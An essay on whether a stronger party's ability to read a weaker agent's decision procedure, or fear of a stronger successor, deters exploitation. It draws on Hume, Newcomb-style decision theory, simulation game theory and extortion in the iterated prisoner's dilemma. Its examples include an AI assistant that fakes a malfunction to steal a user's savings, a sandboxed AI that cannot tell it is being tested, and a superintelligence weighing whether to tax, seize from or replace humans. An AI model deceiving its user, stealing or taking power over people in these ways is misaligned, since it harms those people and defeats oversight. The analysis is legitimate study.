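# Can observability of an agent's decision procedure deter exploitation by a stronger party?

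## The question and the ideas it rests on

Whether the strong have any reason of their own to treat the weak gently is an old question in moral philosophy. In *Of Justice*, the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argues that rules of justice and property exist only because they are useful. He tests the claim with cases where they would not be useful, including unlimited abundance, a shipwreck, and a good man fallen among ruffians, and he thinks justice does not apply in any of them. Another case is a species of rational creatures living among human beings, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thinks the laws of humanity would oblige people to treat such creatures gently, but justice would not restrain anyone. The creatures would keep their possessions only by permission,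 and compassion alone would limit what the strong did to them.

Hume's reason is that such secure power never brings any inconvenience on those who exercise it. He knew that people misjudge whether they have such power. He writes that Europeans' superiority over the peoples they called barbarous tempted them to imagine they had it, and that they threw off both justice and humanity. But in his imagined case the premise is true by construction, because the only creatures who might cause inconvenience are too weak to do so.

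The case changes if the strong can read the weak, meaning they can find out exactly how a weak creature makes its decisions, and if they expect someone stronger still to come along later and read them. The weak are as helpless as before, but a third party can now inconvenience the strong. Does a strong agent in this position have a self-interested reason not to exploit a weak one? The question leaves out compassion because a compassionate agent would hold back even if no one could read it.

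### Two readings that need separate arguments

The *stronger party* can impose an outcome on the *weaker party*. A *successor* is a later agent that can, in turn, impose an outcome on the stronger party. *Inspection* means reading or simulating another agent's decision procedure, or proving facts about it, before acting.

The stronger party can inspect the weaker party's decision procedure. Whether this deters exploitation depends on what the stronger party learns about how the weaker one would respond, and whether that knowledge makes exploitation more or less attractive. An even stronger successor can also inspect the stronger party. Deterrence then depends on what the successor will do with its findings, and whether the stronger party cares enough about that to change its conduct today.

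An argument for one of these ideas does not carry over to the other, though they are easy to confuse because both fit the phrase "agents that can see each other's decision-making". A proof that a fully legible weak agent can deter an attacker would not show whether a successor cares how its own victim once treated somebody else. And a successor could punish exploitation even if the stronger party had never been able to read the weaker one. The two ideas do meet in one kind of rule, under which an agent spares only those who would themselves spare others. To apply that rule, the agent has to examine the decision-making of agents weaker than itself.

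### The running example

The stronger party chooses once whether to *spare* or *exploit* the weaker party. If it spares, each gets 2. If it exploits, it gets 3 and the weaker party gets 0. Later, the stronger party may become the weaker one, with a successor deciding whether to spare or exploit it.

In a single encounter, the stronger party gets 3 by exploiting and 2 by sparing, so it does better to exploit. But an agent that exploits once and is exploited once ends with 3, while an agent that spares once and is spared once ends with 4. Everyone who occupies both roles would therefore prefer a world of sparing. That preference alone gives nobody a reason to spare, because the successor faces its own choice between 3 and 2. Nothing in the payoffs ties that choice to what the stronger party did earlier, so something else has to.

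In this bare version, the weaker party has no move. Its way of deciding matters to the stronger party only if it can act, for example by resisting, or by handing over or destroying what the stronger party wants.

### Procedures, records and equilibria

A *decision procedure* is the rule or program that determines what an agent would do in every situation, including those that never arise. A *record* is what the agent has done. An agent that has never met anyone weaker has no record of how it treats weaker parties, but its decision procedure still determines how it would treat them.

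Game theory makes nearly the same distinction. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, call any sequence of actions a *history*. A *strategy* is a plan that names an action for every history at which a player would have to move, even if play never reaches it. Their opening example is a small entry game. Player 1 either stays out, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 5, or goes in. If player 1 goes in, player 2 either fights, which gives both 0, or cooperates, which gives both 2. If player 1 stays out, the record contains only "Out", so nobody can tell from it whether player 2 would have fought.

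A *best response* is the action or strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others will do. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The entry game has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, player 1 enters and player 2 cooperates. In the other, player 1 stays out because player 2 would fight, and planning to fight doesn't lower player 2's payoff because player 1 never enters.

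The second arrangement is suspect because, if player 1 did go in, player 2 would do better to cooperate and take 2 than to fight and take 0. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules out such cases by requiring that each player's strategy remain best for that player after every possible history, including after someone has broken the rule. Only entry followed by cooperation meets this requirement. In the running example, with a single choice and no successor, exploiting is the only equilibrium by either standard.

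A *commitment* is a policy that an agent fixes in advance and will not revise when it is time to act. If player 2 could commit to fighting, and player 1 could see the commitment, player 1 would stay out and player 2 would get 5 instead of 2. Both conditions matter. Player 1 cannot react to a commitment it does not know about. And if player 2 has made no commitment, a player 1 that can inspect it will see that it would cooperate after entry, and so player 1 enters.

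### Three decision theories

Equilibrium concepts assume that each agent makes the best choice given what the others do. Decision theorists disagree about what "best" means when someone else can predict the choice. The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over possible states of the world S, of the probability of S *if* A, multiplied by the value of doing A in S. Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret the "if" in this formula.

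An agent that follows *causal decision theory* (CDT) judges an act only by what it would cause. In the agent's calculations, an act changes the probability of a state only to the extent that it influences that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that CDT evaluates acts by their efficacy rather than their auspiciousness.

An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability to judge how likely each state is given that it has done an act, and picks the act that would be the best news. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, lists as an advantage of EDT that its followers always choose an act at least as desirable as the alternatives, which defenders of causal decision theory have to deny.

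*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is the newest of the three. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would yield the best outcome. The agent then takes into account every place where the function, or an accurate model of it, is being run, including in someone else's reasoning.

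Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows where these differ. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts the million in the opaque box if she predicts that the agent will take only that box. Otherwise, she leaves it empty.

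The CDT agent reasons that its choice can't change whether the opaque box is full. If q is the probability that the box is full, taking it alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. So the agent takes both, and usually leaves with $1,000. The EDT agent calculates that taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, while taking both is worth $11,000, so it takes only the opaque box. The FDT agent does the same, because it reasons that the predictor's model and the agent will give the same answer, like two working calculators given the same sum.

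EDT and FDT disagree in a different case. Suppose that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. On the usual formulation, EDT advises against smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. CDT and FDT both advise smoking. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the difference is that a predictor models the agent's decision and a lesion does not. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that FDT recommends the same acts as CDT whenever the agent's own action is the only thing that depends on its decision function. Inspection breaks that condition because the inspector's model of the agent also depends on that function.

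The running example turns out to have the same shape as Newcomb's problem. Suppose a successor is certain to appear, and add up what the stronger party gets across both encounters:

| Stronger party's choice | Successor spares it | Successor exploits it |
|---|---|---|
| Spare the weaker party | 4 | 2 |
| Exploit the weaker party | 5 | 3 |

Exploiting is better by 1 in each column, just as taking two boxes is better by $1,000 in each, so decision theorists say that exploiting *dominates*. But dominance settles a choice without controversy only if the column does not depend on the row. *Decision Theory FAQ* (Muehlhauser and crazy88, 2013) gives the example of stealing a coat. A thief is better off with the coat whether or not the police charge him, but stealing it may still be foolish because it raises the chance of a charge.

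Much therefore depends on *how* the successor's choice might depend on the stronger party's. If the successor reacts to the stronger party's record, exploiting now causes trouble later, and even a CDT agent will take that into account, as the coat thief should. If the successor reads the stronger party's decision procedure, the act itself has no effect on the successor's choice. The procedure produces both the act and whatever the successor concludes, so the decision theories disagree, as they do in Newcomb's problem.

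The gap narrows, though, if the agent can prepare. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a CDT agent would readily make a binding commitment to take one box, provided it took effect before the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise allows that a defender of CDT can call it rational to cultivate a one-boxing disposition while calling the act of one-boxing irrational. CDT's defenders and critics still disagree about what an agent should do if it arrives unprepared.

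Ellery Eells defended EDT by arguing that it recommends taking both boxes after all. He reasoned that an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires already has all the evidence about the prediction that its choice could supply. According to the same encyclopedia, later work in this line allows EDT and CDT to disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. A successor with greater powers of inspection might well be such a predictor.

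FDT has drawn sharper criticism. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, describes someone who can escape ruin by paying a very reliable blackmailer $1 and will never face such a choice again. Under FDT, the person should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom receive the demand. The critic finds this insane because the demand has already arrived and refusing can't change that. He grants that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. His more technical complaint is that FDT requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give, and that nobody has explained how to compute probabilities under such a supposition. This is a real gap whatever one thinks about blackmail, and it will matter most where a successor's model of the agent is only roughly accurate.

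The critic adds that an agent need not follow FDT to refuse blackmail. A CDT agent also refuses if it is so proud that it would rather ruin both itself and the blackmailer than submit. A blackmailer who can read both agents before deciding whether to make the demand would find them equally poor targets.

Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from 2020, 31% of the 1,071 respondents on the problem favoured one box and 39% favoured two, while most of the others chose neither answer. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an analysis of the same survey, reports that specialists lean further toward two boxes, with 73% of 48 decision theorists favouring two and 21% favouring one. An argument for restraint that works only for one-boxers therefore rests on a contested premise.

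### What an answer depends on

Whether observability deters exploitation depends on three kinds of assumptions. The assumptions about *reasoning* cover the decision theory each agent follows, what it expects of the others, and how much better one agent can think than another. This difference in ability matters a great deal in program games, where each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action.

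Assumptions about *commitment* concern whether an agent will do what its policy prescribes when the time comes. In the entry game, a player who carries out the threat to fight hurts itself. In the running example, by contrast, a successor that punishes an exploiter by exploiting it gains, getting 3 instead of 2. The successor gives up that gain when it spares an agent that behaved well, so a chain of successors can restrain anyone only if the promise to spare such agents is credible.

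Assumptions about *observation* concern what a reader sees and how far it can trust what it sees. A successor might see only the record, or the whole decision procedure, or a version the stronger party prepared for show. It might misread an honest agent. It might also never arrive, in which case any deterrence must come from the stronger party's belief that a successor could arrive.

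## What the stronger party gains by reading the weaker one

An agent that can read another before dealing with it usually gains something, but whether the other agent also gains depends on the game. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) model this in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. They take any game in which two players choose at the same time and give one of them, the simulator, the option to pay a cost c to learn what the other player will do and then play its best response. The other player knows the option exists but can't tell whether the simulator has used it.

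The model makes two strong assumptions. The first is that a simulator that reads the other agent learns its exact action without error. The second is that the simulator then always chooses the action with the highest payoff for itself, so it never carries out a threat that would leave it worse off.

How much is a look worth? Suppose the other player takes action b with probability q(b), and u(a, b) is the simulator's payoff when it answers b with a. The *value of information* of simulating is

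Σ q(b) × max u(a, b) − max Σ q(b) × u(a, b),

where both sums run over the other player's actions b and both maxima are over the simulator's own actions a. The first term is what the simulator expects if it can fit its action to each b. The second is what it expects from the best single action it could choose blind. The difference is zero when the other player's action is certain, because there is nothing left to learn. It is also zero when one action is best for the simulator whatever the other player does. If the simulator sometimes looks and sometimes doesn't, the value of information must equal c exactly, since otherwise it would do better to look always or never.

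Proposition 7 of the paper covers the extreme values of c. If c is negative, meaning the simulator is paid to simulate, then simulating beats every other option. The simulated player knows that the simulator will see its action and respond, so it effectively moves first and can choose the action that leads to the response it likes best. If c exceeds the difference between the simulator's highest possible payoff and the payoff it can guarantee itself, the simulator never simulates, and the equilibria are those of the original game.

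The weaker party's hope comes from the first half of that result, because being read can serve as a visible commitment. In one of the paper's examples, a "commitment game", only the simulated player gains.

### The trust game

In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings earning no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. If it defects, it pretends to malfunction and steals the whole $150,000. Alice can't check which it will do, so she expects theft and turns down the offer, and neither side makes anything.

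Bobble then shares part of the AI's source code, so that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it would do. The AI either can't tell that it is in the sandbox or can't act on the knowledge. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game becomes:

| Alice's choice | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Trust blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
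| Simulate, then trust only a cooperator | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

In the equilibrium where Alice and Bobble do business, both sides randomise. It would be unstable for Alice to simulate every time and Bobble to cooperate every time, because Alice could save $7,000 by trusting Bobble without simulating. If she always did that, Bobble would steal.

Let t be the probability that Alice trusts blindly rather than simulating Bobble first, with payoffs in thousands of dollars. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates. If it defects, it gets 150 when she trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates, for an average of 150t. The two options are equal when t is 1/6, so Alice simulates with probability 5/6. Now let d be the probability that Bobble defects. Alice gets 25 − 125d on average from blind trust and 18 − 25d from simulating, and these are equal when d is 7/100. At that rate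 of defection, Alice makes $16,250 on average and Bobble makes $25,000, whereas both made nothing without simulation. If simulation were free, it would give Alice 0.93 × 25, or 23.25, which is 7 more than the 16.25 she gets from blind trust and equals what she pays to simulate.

If the cost of simulating falls, the AI steals less often, because it steals with probability c/100, where c is the cost in thousands of dollars. Alice still looks 5/6 of the time, since that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. This equilibrium holds while the cost is below $20,000. At $20,000, the AI steals one time in five and Alice does just as well by walking out. The old equilibrium, in which Alice walks out without looking, also survives, because if she is sure the AI will steal, paying to confirm it wastes money. Only a subsidy for looking removes that equilibrium.

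Kovařík and colleagues prove that this happens in many games besides the example. In what they call a *generalised trust game*, both players would be better off than in any existing equilibrium if the simulated player could publicly commit to an action first. If such a game also meets a technical condition about ties, allowing simulation always adds an equilibrium that is strictly better for both players, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

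The inspector here is the vulnerable party. Alice, who could lose her savings, reads an AI that has the power to take everything, so inspection protects her from potential theft. A strong inspector facing a weak subject is in a different position, because nobody can rob it and it needs no reassurance, so this is not clearly good news for the weak.

The trust game fits a successor better if the successor is deciding whether to trust the stronger party with resources or freedom to act. The successor must also stand to lose from misplaced trust and gain from well-placed trust. The successor would look for signs that the stronger party will betray *it*, and the game doesn't include how the stronger party once treated somebody weaker.

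### When being read does harm

Without trust, the results are much less favorable to the agent under inspection. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. Proposition 22 shows that, whatever the cost of simulation, a simulator that would get v in equilibrium without the option to simulate gets at least v with it, and the other player gets at most −v. This is because the simulator can always decline to simulate, and when it does simulate, its best response is by definition the worst one for its opponent.

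The paper illustrates this with a guessing game. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to N. If the numbers match, the simulated player pays the simulator 1, and otherwise the simulator pays 1. When N is 10 and the simulator doesn't look at the other player's number, it loses 0.8 per round on average. If it can look for free, it wins 1 every round, because the simulated player's only defence was that its number was unknown.

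Exploiting the weak is rarely zero-sum. In the running example, the stronger party gains 1 from exploitation and the weaker party loses 2. The ability to read can even leave both players worse off, as Example 24 of the paper shows. One player proposes a joint business that would earn each of them 100. After accepting, the second player puts the profits in an account protected by a four-letter password. The first player can then try to guess the password or leave the account alone. A correct guess gives the first player 200 and the second −10, while a wrong guess sends the first player to jail, for a payoff of −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, guessing isn't worth the risk, so the business goes ahead. But if the first player can easily simulate the second, it would learn the password and steal the money, so the second player refuses to collaborate.

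A small change to the running example shows the same thing. Suppose the weaker party can hide what the stronger party wants in one of two places, and an exploiter who searches the wrong place gets nothing. If the weaker party picks the place at random, blind exploitation is worth half of 3, or 1.5, and sparing is worth 2, so the stronger party spares. If the stronger party can read where the thing is, exploiting is worth 3 again, minus the amount by which reading reduces the payoff. As long as that amount is below 1, the stronger party reads and exploits, and the weaker party's payoff drops from 2 to 0 because inspection has removed the opacity that deterred exploitation.

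Sometimes both players do best when reading has a moderate price. The paper's appendix combines the password game with a guessing game so lopsided that Alice shouldn't play it unless she can read Bob, the simulated player. Bob chooses which game they play, and either player can walk away. If reading is free, Bob walks away because Alice would empty his account. If reading is impossible, Alice walks away because Bob would pick the guessing game. If reading costs 101, it is worth Alice's while to read Bob occasionally to protect herself in the guessing game, but not to steal the 100 she could gain by theft. In equilibrium, she reads him a quarter of the time, Bob picks the guessing game less than 1% of the time, and their average payoffs are roughly 100 and 75.

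No simple rule separates the games where reading helps from those where it hurts. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, for games in general, it is co-NP-hard to decide whether simulation produces an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every existing one. No efficient method for deciding this is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

### Randomness the reader can't predict

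Most readers would not know an agent's exact password. The agent might pick it with a physical random number generator, in which case its code shows only that the password is random. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) reworked the model for this case in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, so that the simulator learns the probabilities of the other agent's actions but not the action itself. In rock-paper-scissors against a robot that plays each move with probability one third, a reader who knows its exact move wins every round, while one who knows only the probabilities gains no advantage.

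A weak agent with something to hide is protected if the stronger party can read only the probabilities of its actions. Bob's password is safe again, and the paper proves that in some games reading probabilities makes both players better off while reading exact actions does not. In the hiding version of the running example, the stronger party now learns only that each place is equally likely. Its payoff from exploiting returns to 1.5, so it spares the weaker party. The weaker party needs a source of randomness that the stronger party can't predict, which may be hard to get if the gap in ability is wide.

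The change undermines trust. The 2024 trust game has slightly different payoffs: 20 each if Alice trusts and Bob's robot cooperates, −100 for her and 100 for Bob if it defects, and nothing if she walks out. Looking at the robot costs Alice 2. Suppose Bob submits a robot that always cooperates. He could swap it for one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice, having read it, would still trust it, so he has reason to keep lowering the probability. If the robot cooperates with probability q, trusting it is worth 120q − 100 to Alice. At 85% she just recovers the cost of looking. But once she has looked, that money is gone whatever she does, so Bob can go down to 83.3%, where trusting is worth nothing to her and she still has no reason to walk out. Alice can foresee that looking would leave her 2 worse off, so she doesn't look, and they are back in the game without looking, where she walks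 out.

The same reasoning shows that simulation cannot benefit both players in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's choice before acting, provided the simulated player never picks a response when another would be better for both. This should worry a successor that hopes to establish trust in the stronger party by reading its decision procedure. With private randomness, the stronger party can be just trustworthy enough for the successor to go ahead, and keep the rest of the surplus.

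Reading Bob's robot becomes useful to Alice only once she has a credible alternative to full trust. Suppose she can trust Bob partially, which gives each of them 10 if the robot cooperates, and gives her −25 and him 25 if it defects. She then chooses full trust over partial trust only if q, the robot's probability of cooperating, is at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. Below that she switches to partial trust, which costs Bob money, so he can't lower q as far as before. At 88.2%, full trust earns her nearly 6, enough to cover the cost of looking. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob mostly submits the 88.2% robot but sometimes submits one that always defects, and Alice sometimes looks and sometimes trusts partially without looking. If looking costs 2, Bob submits the robot that always defects 8% of the time, and Alice comes out about 3.4 ahead.

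### Extorting an opponent that learns predictably

All of this concerns a single encounter. When the same two agents meet many times, the stronger one may be able to profit from knowing how the weaker one adapts. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows how much it can gain.

In each round of the game, players X and Y each cooperate or defect. Each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. X's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Y may have a longer memory, but it provably doesn't help him.

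X can choose her four probabilities so that the players' average scores obey a linear equation whatever Y does. Press and Dyson derived this from a determinant that equals zero, which is why game theorists call these *zero-determinant strategies*, but a shorter argument also shows it. After each round, X's probability of cooperating next time differs by some amount from what she just did, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. These changes must average out to zero in the long run, because her probability of cooperating always stays between 0 and 1. If X picks her probabilities so that each change equals a fixed weighted sum of the two players' payoffs in that round, plus a constant, then the same weighted sum of their average scores, plus that constant, must be zero whatever Y does.

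An extortioner, X, uses this to claim a multiple of the other player Y's gains. With an extortion factor of 3, X's average score always exceeds the mutual-defection payoff of 1 by three times as much as Y's does. X can enforce this by cooperating with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after Y alone defected, 7/26 after X alone defected, and 0 after mutual defection. Y can then raise his score only by raising X's three times as much. His best reply is to cooperate every time, while X defects in four rounds out of eleven. X then averages about 3.73 and Y about 1.91. Mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each.

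To do this, X needs to know only that Y adjusts his play to raise his own score without considering that she might change her own play, so she hardly needs to read his code. Press and Dyson call such a player "evolutionary". In ten numerical runs with an extortion factor of 5, they let Y improve in small steps, each time under a different assumption about which changes were easiest for him. All ten ended with X at her maximum score of 3.94 and Y at 1.59. They had no proof that this must always happen, but every other run they tried ended the same way.

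If Y realises that X might change her strategy, he can also refuse to cooperate, accepting low scores for both in the hope that she will ask for less. This turns the game into an ultimatum. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) similarly argues that players who anticipate the extortioner's move before deciding whether to go along can push her towards a fairer strategy. But if X has fixed her strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", Y only hurts himself by resisting. Inspecting Y's decision procedure would let X see at once whether he is the kind of opponent who would refuse, whereas otherwise she has to watch for signs of refusal. She doesn't necessarily need his code, since, as *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) observes, repeated play gives each side enough data to estimate the other's strategy.

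X can extort only so much, because she has to leave Y enough to keep him cooperating. As the extortion factor grows, her best score approaches 13/3 and his falls towards 1, which he could get by never cooperating. Y's behaviour therefore gives X a self-interested reason for restraint, but an extortion factor of 3 still leaves him less than half of what he would have gained from honest cooperation.

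Biologists soon asked whether extortion could last in an evolving population. Two extortioners with a factor of 3 do badly against each other, because each enforces a surplus three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) concludes that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable and give way to less coercive ones. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) examines the full range of zero-determinant strategies and finds that the generous ones succeed and that evolving populations spend a disproportionate amount of time near them.

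These replies assume that everyone belongs to one population. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion has much better prospects when the two players come from separate populations, and gives the example of host species enslaving the organisms that live inside them. An extortioner that meets only its victims avoids the losses it would suffer against other extortioners. The case of strong and weak agents is uncomfortably close to this two-population case.

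Evidence on how well extortion works against other opponents is mixed. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports experiments with human players that support its title, although the only earlier laboratory test had seemed to refute Press and Dyson. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that does well across diverse settings. So the success of extortion depends heavily on the opponent, and a stronger party with powers of inspection can find out in advance what kind of opponent it faces.

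### The weaker party that can do nothing

In the bare version of the running example, the weaker party has no move, so the stronger party's payoffs don't depend on what sort of agent it faces. Both terms in the formula for the value of information are 3, so the stronger party gains nothing by reading the weaker one's decision procedure, and it would exploit even after reading it. Learning that the weaker party is generous, or that it would take terrible revenge if it ever got the chance, wouldn't change the payoff of 3. Reading can deter the stronger party only if it reveals something the weaker party would actually do that brings the payoff from exploiting below 2.

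## What the weaker party can commit to

If the weaker party also has a move to make, the stronger party may have a reason to read it, but may also wish that it couldn't. Kovařík and colleagues show this with their commitment game, in which the stronger party, the reader, chooses a row and the weaker party chooses a column. Each cell gives the reader's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
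| D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without reading, the weaker party plays L, because its payoff from L is 1 higher than from R in either row. The reader answers with D, so the reader gets 2 and the weaker party gets 1. If the reader sees the column before it picks a row, and the weaker party has settled on R, the reader's best response is U, which gives the reader 1 and the weaker party 2. The weaker party therefore settles on R, and the ability to read reduces the reader's payoff from 2 to 1.

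If looking is free, the old outcome survives as an equilibrium in which the reader doesn't look, since a reader that is certain of L loses nothing by playing D blind. But if there is even a tiny chance that the weaker party will play R by accident, the reader does better by looking. And if somebody pays the reader any amount to look, the old equilibrium disappears.

Reducing the reader's payoff by c for each look doesn't restore the reader's position either. For any c below 2/3, there is an equilibrium in which the reader looks half the time and otherwise plays U without looking, while the weaker party cheats by playing L with probability c/2. When c is 0.2, the weaker party cheats one time in ten and still averages a payoff of 2, and the reader averages 0.9.

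The weaker party does even better if the reader can see only the probabilities of its actions. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, show that a player who can commit to a random mixture does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game. Here the weaker party can commit to playing L slightly less than a third of the time. U is still the reader's best response, and the weaker party averages almost 2⅓ and the reader about 2/3.

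### A harvest that stops

The commitment game contains no threat, because the weaker party makes its choice and the reader adapts. In the running example, the weaker party has to react to being exploited, so it needs a policy for what to do afterwards.

Suppose the weaker party grows a harvest worth 4 each season. A stronger party can spare the weaker one and take half, or exploit it and take everything, spoiling 1 in the process and keeping 3. The weaker party's policy is to keep planting until somebody takes more than half, and then never to plant again.

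Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the stronger party's *discount factor*, the value it puts on a payoff next season relative to the same payoff now. Sparing forever is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + ... = 2/(1 − δ). Exploiting is worth 3 once and nothing afterwards. So sparing is at least as good whenever δ is 1/3 or more.

The weaker party can keep more than half. If its policy lets the stronger party take x each season, the stronger party does at least as well by complying as long as x is at least 3(1 − δ). When δ is 0.9, this minimum is 0.3, so the weaker party would keep 3.7 out of 4 against an opponent that could take everything. The more patient the opponent is, the less the weaker party has to give up.

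This result is suspiciously favorable to the weaker party, and it depends on demanding assumptions. The weaker party must be able to withhold or destroy something the stronger party wants.

The policy must also be in place before the inspection and stay in place afterwards. Kovařík and colleagues warn that an agent might show fake source code, or change the code after sharing it. Even an honest agent may be tempted to abandon its policy later. Suppose the stronger party seizes one harvest, then promises to take only half of later ones. If the weaker party believes this, it does better to plant again and keep 2 a season than to continue its strike. A stronger party that foresees this will seize a harvest first and then make the promise.

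Finally, the weaker party's policy must depend on what the stronger party does. If the weaker party will keep planting after every seizure, the stronger party has no reason to hold back. The same is true if the weaker party will stop planting whatever happens, since the stronger party may as well take 3 now.

### Restraint without a commitment

Exploiters sometimes hold back even when their victims have committed to nothing, because people produce less when they expect to lose what they make. In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson based a theory of predatory government on this observation. In his theory, a roving bandit takes everything and moves on, while a *stationary bandit*, who has settled down and has no rivals, takes only a share so that people still have a reason to produce what he will take from next year.

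Suppose the weaker party produces 8 if it keeps everything, and its output falls linearly to zero as the share taken rises to 100%. If the stronger party takes a share t, output is 8(1 − t) and the stronger party collects 8t(1 − t). It collects the most when t is one half. Output is then 4 and each side gets 2, as in the harvest example.

Here the stronger party, a stationary bandit, sets the share it takes, and half is best for it only because of how quickly output falls. If the weaker party were desperate enough to keep producing 4 until it lost nine tenths of its crop, the stronger party would take nine tenths. Inspection would help the stronger party find that point, so it would not protect the weaker party. A weaker party with a fixed policy instead chooses the share at which it stops producing, and can stop well before it has to.

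In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) applies Olson's reasoning to an artificial superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that humans own. Thompson first assumes that humans can still punish theft. The superintelligence trades if punishing theft would leave the humans better off than tolerating it, because only then would they carry out the punishment. Thompson then removes the humans' advantages one at a time.

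In the case closest to Olson's, the humans can neither punish the superintelligence nor leave. It gets S by seizing everything now, T each period by taking a tolerable share, and only s in each period after a seizure, because the humans no longer have much reason to produce. It takes the share rather than everything if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The harvest example fits this formula, with S = 3, T = 2 and s = 0, and again δ must be at least 1/3. Thompson gets the same inequality when humans can flee to a rival superintelligence that takes less. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and concludes that it would be a "rational autocrat". He accepts that the same reasoning applies to a slave-owner who feeds and educates slaves to get more out of them, so the weaker party may still be heavily exploited under this kind of restraint.

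The argument depends heavily on the assumption that T is greater than s. If it is, a sufficiently patient superintelligence will always hold back, but otherwise no amount of patience helps. Suppose that after seizing everything, the superintelligence could use the land and energy to run machines that earn it 2.5 a season. Then s is 2.5 and T is 2, so it does better to seize. Now suppose that installing the machines makes it lose 10 in the first season. An impatient superintelligence would leave the humans alone, but one with a discount factor above 0.96 would replace them, so patience can work against the humans when replacement is possible.

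Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. A superintelligence might leave zinc production to humans, even if it were better at it, because it might have better uses for its time. That explains why it might use human labour while humans are around, but it doesn't show that human output is worth more than the resources humans live on.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the superintelligence gets only one chance to take from the humans. Drawing on Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa, he proposes that the humans produce just enough to live on. This leaves the superintelligence nothing worth stealing, so it has to pay in advance for any zinc it wants. It will do this if β ≥ I/E, where E is its payoff from trade, I is its payoff from ignoring the humans, and β is its discount factor for the wait.

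This strategy is appealing for a weaker party because it requires no threat. The humans have already cut production when the superintelligence chooses. Thompson describes human welfare as worsening from case to case, which is odd because, by his own payoffs, humans who trade this way get their best outcome, while taxed humans lose something every period.

Thompson's model ends when the humans deliver the zinc. But he assumes the superintelligence is strong enough to collect an unpaid debt by force, so it could also accept the zinc and then take back its payment. Humans who expected that would not do the work. Trading on credit protects them only if they can use up or hide the payment before the superintelligence comes back for it.

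### If the reader can misread

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that commitment may be fragile. The advantage of moving first disappears if the second mover's observation of the first mover's choice is even slightly noisy.

The commitment game shows why. Suppose the reader misreads the column 1% of the time and there is an equilibrium in which the weaker party always plays R. A reader that sees L would then conclude that it had misread, and would still play U. The weaker party could therefore switch to L and get 3, so this can't be an equilibrium. The only equilibrium without randomisation is the original one, in which the weaker party gets 1.

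Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on leaving out mixed equilibria, in which players randomise. When the noise is small, the games Bagwell analysed always have a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome under perfect observation. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, points out that Bagwell had noticed such an equilibrium himself.

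In the commitment game with 1% noise, the weaker party plays R about 99.5% of the time. The reader plays U when it sees R, and when it sees L it plays D about 51% of the time. Because the weaker party occasionally cheats by playing L, the reader can't dismiss every L it sees as a mistake, and it responds with D just often enough to make cheating no better than honesty. The weaker party averages 1.99, compared with 2 under perfect observation. With 10% noise it averages about 1.88.

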